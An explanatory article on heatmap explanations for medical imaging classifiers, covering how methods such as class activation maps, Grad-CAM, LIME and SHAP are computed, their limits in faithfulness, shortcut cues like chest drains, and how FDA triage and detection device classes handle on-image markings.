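# Heatmap Explanations in Medical Imaging AI: Device Approvals, Clinical Trust and Failure Detection

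## What is a heatmap explanation in medical imaging?

A heatmap explanation, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay on a medical image that shows which regions most influenced an AI system's output, according to some method of assigning influence. Red usually marks strong influence and blue marks little. Researchers and vendors have produced heatmaps for chest X-rays, mammograms, CT scans and photographs of the retina, mostly for systems that return a number without showing which parts of the image led to it. Developers, regulators and clinicians want to know whether such a system relied on the relevant part of the image, but how well a heatmap can show this is disputed.

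### From pixels to a flag

When a patient suddenly becomes breathless, a doctor may use a frontal chest radiograph to check for conditions such as pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. A computer represents the radiograph as a grid of brightness values. An image classifier is a program that turns this grid into a score for each category it covers, such as 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.08 for an enlarged heart. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until the scores roughly match the labels on a large collection of past images.

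Many of these classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge. Later layers filter the output of earlier ones and so respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image. These grids are coarse. For example, *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) worked with class maps of 7 by 7 cells for the whole chest. A typical network then averages each grid down to one number, which discards the pattern's location, and combines those numbers into the score.

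To turn a score such as 0.62 into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, and the software flags every film that scores above it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag. In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared CXRDetectAI, which tags chest X-rays as "critical" or "routine" and puts no mark on the image. The manufacturer tested it on 839 radiographs, 190 of them with a pneumothorax. It caught 185 of the 190, a sensitivity of 97.4%, and raised about 21 false alarms among the other 649, a specificity of 96.8%. Those rates are very good, but pneumothorax was unusually common in the test set. If only one film in a hundred showed one, the same rates would produce about three false flags for every true one.

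Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. For example, clearance figures republished by the software firm Innolitics show that a device for detecting spinal fractures on chest X-rays had a sensitivity of 89.3% and a specificity of 89.0% at a threshold of 0.3849. At 0.4834, sensitivity fell to 85.3% and specificity rose to 90.9%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so it does not depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Given one film with a pneumothorax and one without, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.9 scores the film with the pneumothorax higher nine times in ten. A high AUROC does not guarantee useful flags, though. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier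 errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and tested it on films from Stanford Hospital. For oedema, fluid in the lungs, the AUROC at Stanford was still above 0.82. At the old threshold, however, sensitivity fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, which is about one of the 121 films with oedema. The network still tended to score films with oedema above those without, but nearly all of its scores for films with oedema were now below the threshold. Across two models and three test sites, between 47% and 66% of all flags were false, and a reader cannot tell which ones from the flag alone.

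### The overlay, and what it resembles

A heatmap pairs the classifier's score with a location in the image. One simple method, the class activation map, takes the network's last feature maps, adds them together using the classifier's own weights for pneumothorax, and stretches the result to the size of the film. Grad-CAM, the most widely used method in medical imaging, does something similar with gradients and works on more kinds of network. Suppose the heatmap shows a red patch over the top of the patient's right lung.

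A heatmap can look almost identical to the region marked by software built to locate abnormalities. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* describes one such system, from National Taiwan University Hospital, which diagnoses and locates pneumothorax. Its developers had 1,571 training images with pixel-level annotations. When a system of this kind outlines a region, the outline is part of its finding that air is present there, and a radiologist can look at the spot and agree or disagree. A heatmap shows which regions raised the classifier's score. Nobody can confirm that by looking at the patient's film, because the evidence is in the network.

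A heatmap can highlight the right place without faithfully showing how the classifier reached its score. Qiu multiplied a classifier's own map by a second map, which highlights patches that look unusual compared with 1,000 reference radiographs and comes from a network trained without disease labels. In an exploratory comparison, the combined map matched radiologists' boxes better than the two standard heatmaps did, but it was the least faithful of the three to what drove the classifier's score.

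### Why the field took to heatmaps

The main reason was the work needed to label images by hand. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) introduced 108,948 chest X-rays with disease labels that software had extracted from the written reports. Such a label records that an X-ray shows an effusion (fluid around the lung), but not where. A radiologist drew boxes on only 983 of the images, and the paper described boxing all of them as possibly "completely nonviable for the time being". A classifier that learns from whole-image labels gives no location, and Qiu points out that a reader who gets only a probability cannot check the model against the image.

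Class activation maps offered a location for free. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed on everyday photographs that a network could locate objects although its training had involved no boxes at all. Its error rate on a standard localisation test was 37.1%, against 34.2% for an older network that had learned from boxes. (The same network design with boxes reached 26.7%, so the free location was a rough one.)

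A well-known example is *CheXNet*, in which Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer convolutional network on an enlarged version of the same X-ray collection. The model shrank each film to 224 by 224 pixels and returned a probability of pneumonia with a class activation map. On 420 test films it had an F1 score of 0.435, while four radiologists averaged 0.387. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The model is now dated, but its format of a probability beside a coloured film is still used. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* cites a recent systematic review in which visual explanations still dominate diagnostic radiology.

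Checking the heatmaps took much longer to become common. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology from 2016 to early 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and one formally measured the quality of its explanations.

### Plausible and faithful

A heatmap can be judged on its plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what a clinician expects to see marked, and its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model used. A radiologist can judge plausibility at a glance, but testing faithfulness takes an experiment, usually one that hides or alters parts of the image and measures how much the model's score changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes how a heatmap can align closely with a lesion even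 when altering that region hardly changes the prediction.

An implausible map can help a developer. If the colour lands on the letter "R" a technician placed in the corner of the film, and the map is faithful, it has exposed a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Shortcuts can carry a lot of information. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) blacked out a rectangle covering the lungs and trained classifiers on the rest of the film. The AUROC was still 0.74 or higher for five chest conditions. A radiology resident who read images without the relevant region found 2 of 35 cases.

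A plausible but unfaithful map does more harm because it looks exactly like a good explanation. One heatmap in the original CheXNet paper is from a patient with a collapsed right lung (pneumothorax) and a chest tube. The caption, written by a radiologist, credits the model with detecting the abnormal lung. But a chest tube, or drain, is the treatment for pneumothorax, and the map does little to show whether the model detected the lung or the drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a reproduction of CheXNet and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain but only 0.77 for those without, who are the patients still in need of treatment.

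The drain sits on the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung, so a warm patch there does not show which of the two raised the score. The drain figures describe a whole test set and cannot prove what raised that one patient's score, and films with and without drains may differ in other ways. Later evidence points to the drain itself. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) analysed a model trained on medical images and text, and found that its confidence in pneumothorax was higher on films with a drain even when there was no pneumothorax.

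A heatmap can also highlight the right place when the model is using the wrong property of it. Sourget and colleagues also studied glaucoma, which eye doctors recognise partly by the size of the cup, a hollow in the centre of the optic disc, relative to the disc itself. Their heatmaps highlighted the disc, but the classifiers' results changed when the researchers altered the size of the masked disc area for only one of the two groups, healthy or diseased. The classifiers may therefore have been using the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. A heatmap can't distinguish between these two measurements because both come from the same part of the image.

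The distinction still matters for newer models. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered chest X-rays one small patch at a time and recorded which patches changed the answers of medical vision-language models, systems that answer questions about an image in words. For the MedGemma models and Qwen3-VL, the heatmaps on the main dataset tended slightly to favour the patches that had less effect on the answers. They call such maps "reassuring but not faithful". Two conventional X-ray classifiers did better on the tests that compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines, so the poor results do not show that all heatmaps are unreliable.

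### What people want heatmaps to do

Developers want heatmaps to help them find faulty models before release. A developer looks through a few hundred overlays and, if the colour repeatedly falls on a film marker or a pacemaker, goes back to the training data. Some of the maps can be wrong, because a pattern across many cases is enough to reveal the fault. However, the fault must have a visible location. Sourget and colleagues point out that noise from a particular scanner, spread over the whole image, may never show up as a patch.

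Hospitals want something harder to provide, which is a warning when a particular result is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues describe why a heatmap is placed next to each prediction: if the model has relied on an irrelevant region, the person reading the film will notice. This only works if the heatmaps for wrong results differ from those for correct ones. If the colour covers the upper lung in both true and false alarms, it can't help the reader tell them apart, even if it faithfully shows which region the model used.

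Clinicians have to decide when to rely on the AI, and they risk automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when their own reading or other evidence should overrule it. For example, a tired resident sees a normal lung edge on both sides, reads "pneumothorax, 0.91" on the screen, and reports a pneumothorax. A heatmap might prevent the mistake by prompting the resident to recheck the highlighted area and find nothing abnormal there. It might also lead the resident to mistake a faint rib shadow under the red for the edge of a collapsed lung. Durak and colleagues warn that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust as well as reduce it. Establishing which happens more often requires experiments with clinicians, because measurements on the model alone can't show how clinicians will respond.

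## How is a heatmap computed, and what does it leave out?

How a heatmap is calculated determines what can be concluded from it, including whether it can serve as an independent check on the model's score. For many of the convolutional networks used in chest X-ray research, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### The class activation map

Take the typical network described earlier, which scores an image from the averages of its last feature maps. Write Aₖ(u,v) for the value of feature map k in the cell at row u and column v. With H rows and W columns, there are HW cells. The averaging step, known as global average pooling, gives each feature map a mean:

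aₖ = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u,v)

A final linear layer multiplies each mean by a weight wₖ, which training has fixed for one class such as pneumothorax, and adds a constant b, the bias:

z = b + Σₖ wₖ aₖ

Here z is the class score, which can be any number. A fixed curve converts it into the probability shown on the screen (a z of 0 becomes 0.5, and a z of 0.5 becomes 0.62).

Adding things up in a different order brings the locations back. Putting the first formula into the second and swapping the two sums gives:

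z − b = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v) ]

The total is the same, but the bracket now holds one number for each cell. Zhou and colleagues named the grid of these numbers the class activation map:

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v)

A cell has a high value if patterns with positive weights are strong there, and a negative value if patterns with negative weights outweigh them. Each class has its own weights and so its own map. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, while the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

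### Grad-CAM

This recipe only works for networks with exactly this ending. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights with gradients, which are available in any convolutional network. The gradient ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v) is the rate at which the score rises when one cell of one feature map rises slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all cells to get one weight per feature map, adds the maps together with those weights, and sets negative results to zero:

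αₖ = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ ∂z/∂Aₖ(u,v)

L(u,v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u,v))

For a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, the gradient follows directly from the formulas. Raising one cell by 1 raises the mean of its feature map by 1/HW, and so raises the score by wₖ/HW. This is true of every cell, so the average αₖ is also wₖ/HW, and:

L(u,v) = max(0, M(u,v)) / HW

Grad-CAM is then the positive part of the class activation map divided by a constant, HW, which cancels out when software scales the colours. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed this on eight radiographs. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by HW, the two maps differed by at most about 0.000015, compared with a peak value of 31.25.

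This applies to much of the medical literature. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNets and DenseNets among the networks with this ending, and CheXNet is a DenseNet.

### Why the map is no check on the score

Multiplying the rearranged formula by HW gives an identity:

Σᵤᵥ M(u,v) = HW × (z − b)

Added up over the whole image, the map equals the class score minus its bias, times the number of cells. (Zhou and colleagues summed the feature maps instead of averaging them and set the bias to zero, so their map adds up to the score itself.)

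The score "pneumothorax, 0.62" and the red patch on the heatmap show the same evidence, first as a total and then broken down by location, though a radiologist may take them as separate pieces of evidence. Chapagai and colleagues call the map a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence in the score. Any mistake in the feature maps or the weights therefore affects both. For example, a fold of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung on an X-ray. If it triggers the feature map for lung edges, the score goes up and the skin fold turns red. The map would fit the score whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

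The map adds location, which the score lacks, so colour on a film marker can still expose a shortcut. Experiments are needed to find out how often location separates right results from wrong ones, because this can't be derived from the algebra.

### An example with four cells

Suppose the grid is two by two and the network has only two feature maps. The first responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and has a weight of 1. The second responds to lung markings that reach the chest wall, which are evidence against a pneumothorax, so its weight is −0.5. The bias is 0.

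| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map A₁ (weight 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map A₂ (weight −0.5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Class activation map M | 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM, scaled to its maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both feature maps have a mean of 1, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. The four values of M add up to 2, which is 4 × 0.5, as the identity requires. The Grad-CAM overlay shows one quarter in red and the other three without any warm colour. Those three look the same, although two contain evidence against a pneumothorax and the third contains no evidence either way.

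Suppose a second film produces the same patterns at a tenth of the strength. M becomes 0.4, −0.1, 0 and −0.1, the score drops to 0.05 and the probability to 0.51. The overlay is identical to the first one because it is scaled to its own maximum. On a third film, the lung edge is as strong as on the first, but the evidence against is four times as strong. The score is −1 and the probability is 0.27, but the overlay is still the same.

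Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted to locate objects. In an everyday photograph, a region that counts against "dog" probably belongs to something else, such as a cat. When they kept the negative values, the error rate on a localisation test rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But a radiologist deciding whether to believe a flag might well want to see the evidence against it. The same paper describes how to map the regions that lower the score by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example, that map would highlight the two right-hand cells.

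### When Grad-CAM colours the wrong cell

Some networks skip the pooling step and give every cell of every feature map its own weight. The gradient then differs from cell to cell, and averaging it can make the heatmap highlight the wrong place. For example, a single feature map might have a 3 at the top left, a 1 at the top right and zeros below. If the network's weight is 4 for the top right cell and 0 for the others, the score of 4 comes entirely from the top right. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 1 and returns the feature map unchanged, so the heatmap peaks at the top left, which contributed nothing to the score.

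Draelos and Carin propose a correction called HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps. In this example, it gives 4 at the top right and 0 elsewhere. They prove that HiResCAM shows exactly which cells raised the score in any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. Neither method has that guarantee for networks with several such layers.

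The difference can matter clinically. In two CT examples from Draelos and Carin, a network predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that the network was using the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin also showed paid online workers 250 pairs of maps of everyday photographs. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and better focused on the object, even though it was less accurate.

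### From 100 numbers to a smooth picture

The DenseNet that Chapagai and colleagues trained reduces a film of 320 by 320 pixels to feature maps of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1% of the image. If the film spans 35 centimetres of the patient, a cell spans 3.5 centimetres, which is much wider than the thin rim of air in a small pneumothorax. The actual precision is lower still, because every layer of filters draws on neighbouring cells in the layer before, so a cell's value can depend on pixels well outside its square.

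A finer grid helps a heatmap locate objects. Zhou and colleagues removed some of the later layers of a network called GoogLeNet, which changed its grid from 7 by 7 cells to 14 by 14. Localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the network became slightly worse at naming the objects. Selvaraju and colleagues also used a 14 by 14 grid, and suggest that it was too coarse to capture the very thin bicycles in some of their photographs.

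The separate cells aren't visible on the screen because the software enlarges the grid to the size of the film and usually fills the gaps by interpolation. Between a cell with the value 1 and a neighbour with the value 0, it draws a gradual slope through 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, values the network never calculated. The software turns 100 numbers into 102,400 coloured pixels. They form a smooth blob whose rounded outline comes mostly from the interpolation, although it looks as if it traced something in the patient's chest. Where the outline falls also depends on a chosen cut-off. To draw boxes around objects, Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the map's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15%.

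Colour scaling makes weak evidence look strong. Standard practice is to stretch each map to run from 0 to 1, so the highest value gets the strongest colour however small it is. In an extreme case, Selvaraju and colleagues took a photograph of a dog and a cat and added noise too faint for people to notice, until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as robustness, which is fair if the aim is to find the dog. But the map could mislead someone trying to judge how sure the network is, because it can be vivid and well placed even when the probability is practically zero.

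Clipping removes further differences. Chapagai and colleagues scaled the colours in their figures between the 1st and 99.5th percentiles. On a 320 × 320-pixel film, this gives the top 512 or so pixels the same colour, even if one has a far higher value than the rest. These adjustments don't move the map's peak, but comparing two patients' maps requires a common scale, which the usual display doesn't provide.

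### Four other ways to assign influence

Integrated gradients works on pixels instead of feature maps. The obvious approach would be to colour each pixel by its gradient, but gradients vanish when a score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the whole output. Their solution is to start from a baseline image x′, usually black, fade in the real image x step by step, and average the gradient along the way:

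IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output and i is one pixel. The values for all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′). Usually 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral well enough. The map depends heavily on the baseline. The first factor is zero for any pixel that already matches the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel gets no credit, however the network used it. This is a problem on chest X-rays, where a pneumothorax is air and air is among the darkest things shown. The map also depends on the route from baseline to image. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight fade with other routes, which give different maps whose values still add up to the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that their method was the only one of its kind to meet certain reasonable conditions, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn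 (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

Occlusion is the easiest method to understand. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A drop in probability means the covered region mattered. In one photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the side, but covering the wheel affected the classification most. The size of the square changes the result. Selvaraju and colleagues tried sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. The filling matters too. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional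 Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixels instead of grey. Neither filling looks like anything in a normal chest, and as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, a score may fall because the network has never seen such an image. Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice. If a patient has fluid around both lungs, covering one side may barely change the score, because the other side still supports it.

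LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random combinations of them, runs the classifier on each altered image, and fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which superpixels are present. The altered images closest to the original count most in the fit. Each superpixel's coefficient is its influence, and the display shows the top few (ten in the paper's image example). The user has to choose how to divide the image, what to fill the gaps with, how steeply to reduce the weight of less similar images, how many altered images to run and how many superpixels to show. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls the division "crucial" to the explanation, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes how it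 determines which regions can receive any influence. If a chest drain and the edge of the lung are in the same superpixel, LIME cannot separate their influence. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that removing patches won't reveal a cue that is present throughout the image, such as the sepia tone that leads a classifier to label photographs "retro". The overall contrast of a particular X-ray machine's images would be just as hard to find.

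SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of teamwork. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the input as players who join one after another. Each part's share, its Shapley value, is the average change in the output when it joins, over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

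Here n is the number of parts and S runs over every group that does not include part i. The shares add up to the difference between the output for this image and the average output. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts, so software can only sample the possible orders. A classifier also can't process an image with parts missing, so SHAP usually fills the gaps from a set of background images and averages the results. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 random films as the background. Shares calculated against healthy films would measure something different from shares calculated against mixed ones, and filling in the pixels as if they were independent produces patchwork images that an X-ray machine would not. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions, and criticise LIME for choosing its weighting by rule of thumb. Their earlier paper, *An unexpected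 unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), found that this weighting considerably changes how LIME and SHAP divide effects that depend on several features together.

There is no single correct way to divide credit for such combined effects. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs. The first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is always the smaller one. Shapley values give each input half because neither can raise the output alone. Both answers follow correctly from their methods' definitions, and the paper calls it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. Two heatmaps of the same film can therefore disagree without either containing an error. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns clinicians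 against settling such a disagreement by picking the map that matches their own impression, because that would only confirm what they already believed.

### Why transformers need different treatment

The derivation above does not apply to vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks. They cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. A 320-by-320-pixel film cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives 400 tokens, and the network adds one more, the class token. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with information from all the others, in proportions that the network computes separately for each image. In the standard design, the score depends only on the class token from the last layer.

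No step averages the patches into the score, so the sum identity does not carry over. A token's position is also a less reliable guide to where its information came from, because after several layers the token for the top of the left lung can contain information from anywhere on the film. Grad-CAM can still be run on a chosen layer, but after the last attention step the patches no longer affect the class token, so their gradients are zero and the map would be blank. Chapagai and colleagues used the tokens that enter this last step.

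A popular alternative, attention rollout, follows the attention proportions. In each layer, it averages the proportions over the parallel attention units and mixes the result half and half with a term for each token's own information, then it multiplies the layers together (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026). Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that the result does not depend on the class. A patient with a pneumothorax on the right and fluid on the left would get the same map for both findings. Rollout also can't distinguish evidence for a finding from evidence against it. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) shows that both rollout and Grad-CAM can produce diffuse maps of photographs, highlighting two dogs when the prediction concerns only one.

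Chefer and colleagues instead trace the score for one class backwards through the network and divide it among the tokens at every layer. This is difficult because transformers repeatedly add two streams of numbers, which can be negative. A total of 1 may split into 1,001 and −1,000, which sum correctly but don't usefully measure influence. Their method rescales the shares to prevent this and produces a separate map for each class, but like Grad-CAM, it keeps only positive contributions.

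### What no heatmap shows

Even a perfectly faithful map does not show which feature in the coloured region mattered. The formula for M adds up all the feature maps in each cell, of which the network of Chapagai and colleagues has 1,024. This is why the CheXNet map could not separate the collapsed lung from the drain. Strong evidence for and against in the same cell can also cancel out. Software could list the 1,024 contributions separately, but feature maps don't come with medical names. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address how features interact or what logic the network applies to them.

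A heatmap also doesn't show whether the network had a good reason to use a feature. Draelos and Carin observe that if a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct explanation should highlight the tracks. The viewer has to know that tracks are not a train. A radiologist can likewise recognise that a drain is not the disease, if the drain is visible under the colour and the radiologist thinks of it. Nobody can make that judgement about a texture too faint to see.

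A heatmap also covers only one class. The heatmap for pneumothorax leaves a tumour in the other lung uncoloured because the tumour does not raise the pneumothorax score. If training never covered a condition, the model has no weights for it and cannot produce a map. Even on the pneumothorax heatmap, an uncoloured region may still contain a pneumothorax. The feature maps may have failed to respond to a small pocket of air there, or their response may have been outweighed by stronger evidence against pneumothorax.

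## What part have heatmaps played in device approvals?

Heatmaps have played only a small part in US device approvals. Products in the most common class of imaging AI are not allowed to mark a location on the image. Products in other classes are, but many draw boxes or outlines instead of heatmaps. Lunit, a South Korean company whose mammography software does show a heatmap, won clearance by showing that the software was accurate and that radiologists read mammograms better with it. The FDA publishes summaries of such evidence, so anyone can check what a device displays and what its manufacturer tested.

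### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how a device reaches the market. Most imaging AI is in class II and goes through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer names a device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and has to show that the new one is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness.

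A device without a suitable predicate falls into class III, the highest-risk class, by default. The manufacturer can then file a De Novo request asking the FDA to put the device in a lower class. If the FDA agrees, it defines the new device type and lists special controls, the tests and labelling that every later device of that type must have. The device can then serve as a predicate for others.

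Devices that stay in class III need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer can't rely on a predicate and has to prove directly that the device is safe and effective. The FDA "approves" only these devices and "clears" the ones that go through 510(k), but many people use "approval" for all the routes. The US devices below all took the 510(k) or De Novo route.

### What each class of software may show

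Types of imaging AI also differ in what they show the clinician, when they show it, and the evidence used to evaluate them. Standalone testing measures the software's accuracy without a clinician, while a reader study compares clinicians' readings with and without the device.

| Type | What it may output | When the clinician sees it | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage device (CADt) | A flag for the whole examination, with no location | Before reading, in the queue or as an alert | Standalone accuracy and evidence of faster review |
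| Detection aid (CADe) | Marks on suspicious regions | While reading | Standalone accuracy and a reader study |
| Diagnosis aid (CADx) | A score or category, without a search for lesions | While reading | Standalone accuracy and a reader study |
| Detection and diagnosis aid (CADe/x) | Marks with scores | While reading, or after a first reading | Standalone accuracy, including location accuracy, and a reader study |

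Triage software moves the film of a patient with a suspected pneumothorax up the queue and leaves the radiologist to find the problem. A detection aid draws a box around the suspicious part of the chest. A diagnosis aid might rate a breast lump that the radiologist has already found, while a CADe/x device would find the lump and rate it. Autonomous devices read images without a clinician, and by October 2023 their only use was detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

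### The triage rule

The triage class began with Viz.ai's ContaCT, whose De Novo request the FDA granted in February 2018. The software looks for large vessel occlusions, which are blockages in the brain's main arteries that often cause strokes. According to Innolitics' *ContaCT* page, it traces the large arteries on a CT scan taken with contrast dye, measures how far the dye extends, and compares that length with a fixed 60-millimetre threshold. If the length is below the threshold, the software sends an alert with compressed preview images to a specialist's mobile phone.

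The software has already traced the artery, but the specialist sees neither the measurement nor the place where the dye stops. The FDA wrote this restriction into the regulation that defines the device class, 21 CFR 892.2080. A triage device may not mark the original image or otherwise point the user to a specific location in it. It also may not remove cases from the reading queue, and the usual reading process remains the default for every case.

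A device that shows the radiologist a heatmap does not fit this definition, because a heatmap directs attention to a location. A developer can still use heatmaps in-house to look for shortcuts, and a manufacturer that wants radiologists to see them can apply under another class and supply the evidence that class requires.

The FDA's reasoning about ContaCT helps explain why a triage device can reach the market without a study of diagnostic reading. A correct alert gets the specialist involved sooner, and a false one takes a little of the specialist's time. If the software sends no alert, radiologists still read the scan as usual, whether or not there is a blockage. The software therefore changes how soon somebody looks at the scan without affecting what they see in it. A heatmap would undermine this reasoning, because a red patch in the wrong place could draw the radiologist's eye away from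 the disease.

The evidence for ContaCT was limited. On 300 scans, it had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. For 44 patients whose blockage it detected, the alert came an average of 7.3 minutes after the scan, compared with 58.7 minutes for notification under standard care.

HealthPNX, which the FDA cleared in May 2019, applies the same rule to pneumothorax. It analyses a frontal chest X-ray and sends a notification to the radiologist's worklist if it detects a possible pneumothorax. According to Innolitics' *HealthPNX*, the software outputs no image, so it cannot highlight anything. The manufacturer, Zebra Medical Vision, tested it on 588 films from the US and Israel, 146 of which showed a pneumothorax. Its sensitivity of 93.15% and specificity of 92.99% correspond to 136 cases detected, 10 missed and 31 false alarms. For the 167 flagged films, the software does not show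 the radiologist where to look or which flags are false.

Three radiologists also read the films in a simulated queue. Their mean triage time was 69 minutes when they took the films strictly in order of arrival and 8 minutes with HealthPNX. A hospital that already moves urgent requests forward would probably gain less.

Later products show even less than a probability. According to Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage* page, Lunit's chest X-ray triage software displays either "flag" or a blank in the worklist. The evidence can also be lighter than it was for HealthPNX. The FDA cleared Milvue's SmartChest in May 2024 with Lunit's product as the predicate. Milvue measured accuracy and running time but did not have radiologists read from a queue. SmartChest's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.989 on 300 films.

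### When clinicians treated triage as diagnosis

The triage rule depends on somebody reading every scan as carefully as they would without the software. By April 2022, reports from practice had given the FDA reason to doubt that clinicians understood this. The agency reminded health care providers in a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), that triage software cannot rule out a blockage. ContaCT, at the sensitivity it had in testing, would miss about one blockage in eight.

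In the letter, the FDA also noted that a product may cover only some of the brain's arteries, and told providers to check which ones. It warned that using the software for diagnosis could lead to missed or delayed diagnoses, which could result in injury or death. In July 2023, the agency added a reference to a new study of how such software performs in practice but left its recommendations unchanged.

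Heatmaps would not have solved this problem, because it concerns scans without a flag, and a region without colour can still contain disease. The wording on the screen may help more. SmartChest labels an unflagged film "CASE PROCESSED", which looks less like an all-clear than "negative" or "normal" would. Its summary image also carries a notice that the product is for prioritisation only.

### How many products explain their results

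Triage is by far the largest class. Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA issued 140 clearances for 104 deep-learning products that help interpret medical images, as some products returned with new versions. Triage devices made up 59% of the products and detection aids 19%. The split depends heavily on the disease. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage devices, while the 14 for breast cancer included triage, detection, diagnosis and combined devices.

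Because triage devices are not allowed to show a location, the largest group of products offered no explanation. Among the rest, the most common explanation by far was the location of the finding. Five products described the finding in words, such as "round", five gave measurements, such as its size, and one retrieved similar images for comparison. None offered a counterfactual, which is a minimally altered version of the patient's image that would have changed the software's result.

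Even these figures are too high, because they count every location as an explanation, including boxes that are just a detector's findings. They also combine boxes with heatmaps, so fewer products show a heatmap than show a location.

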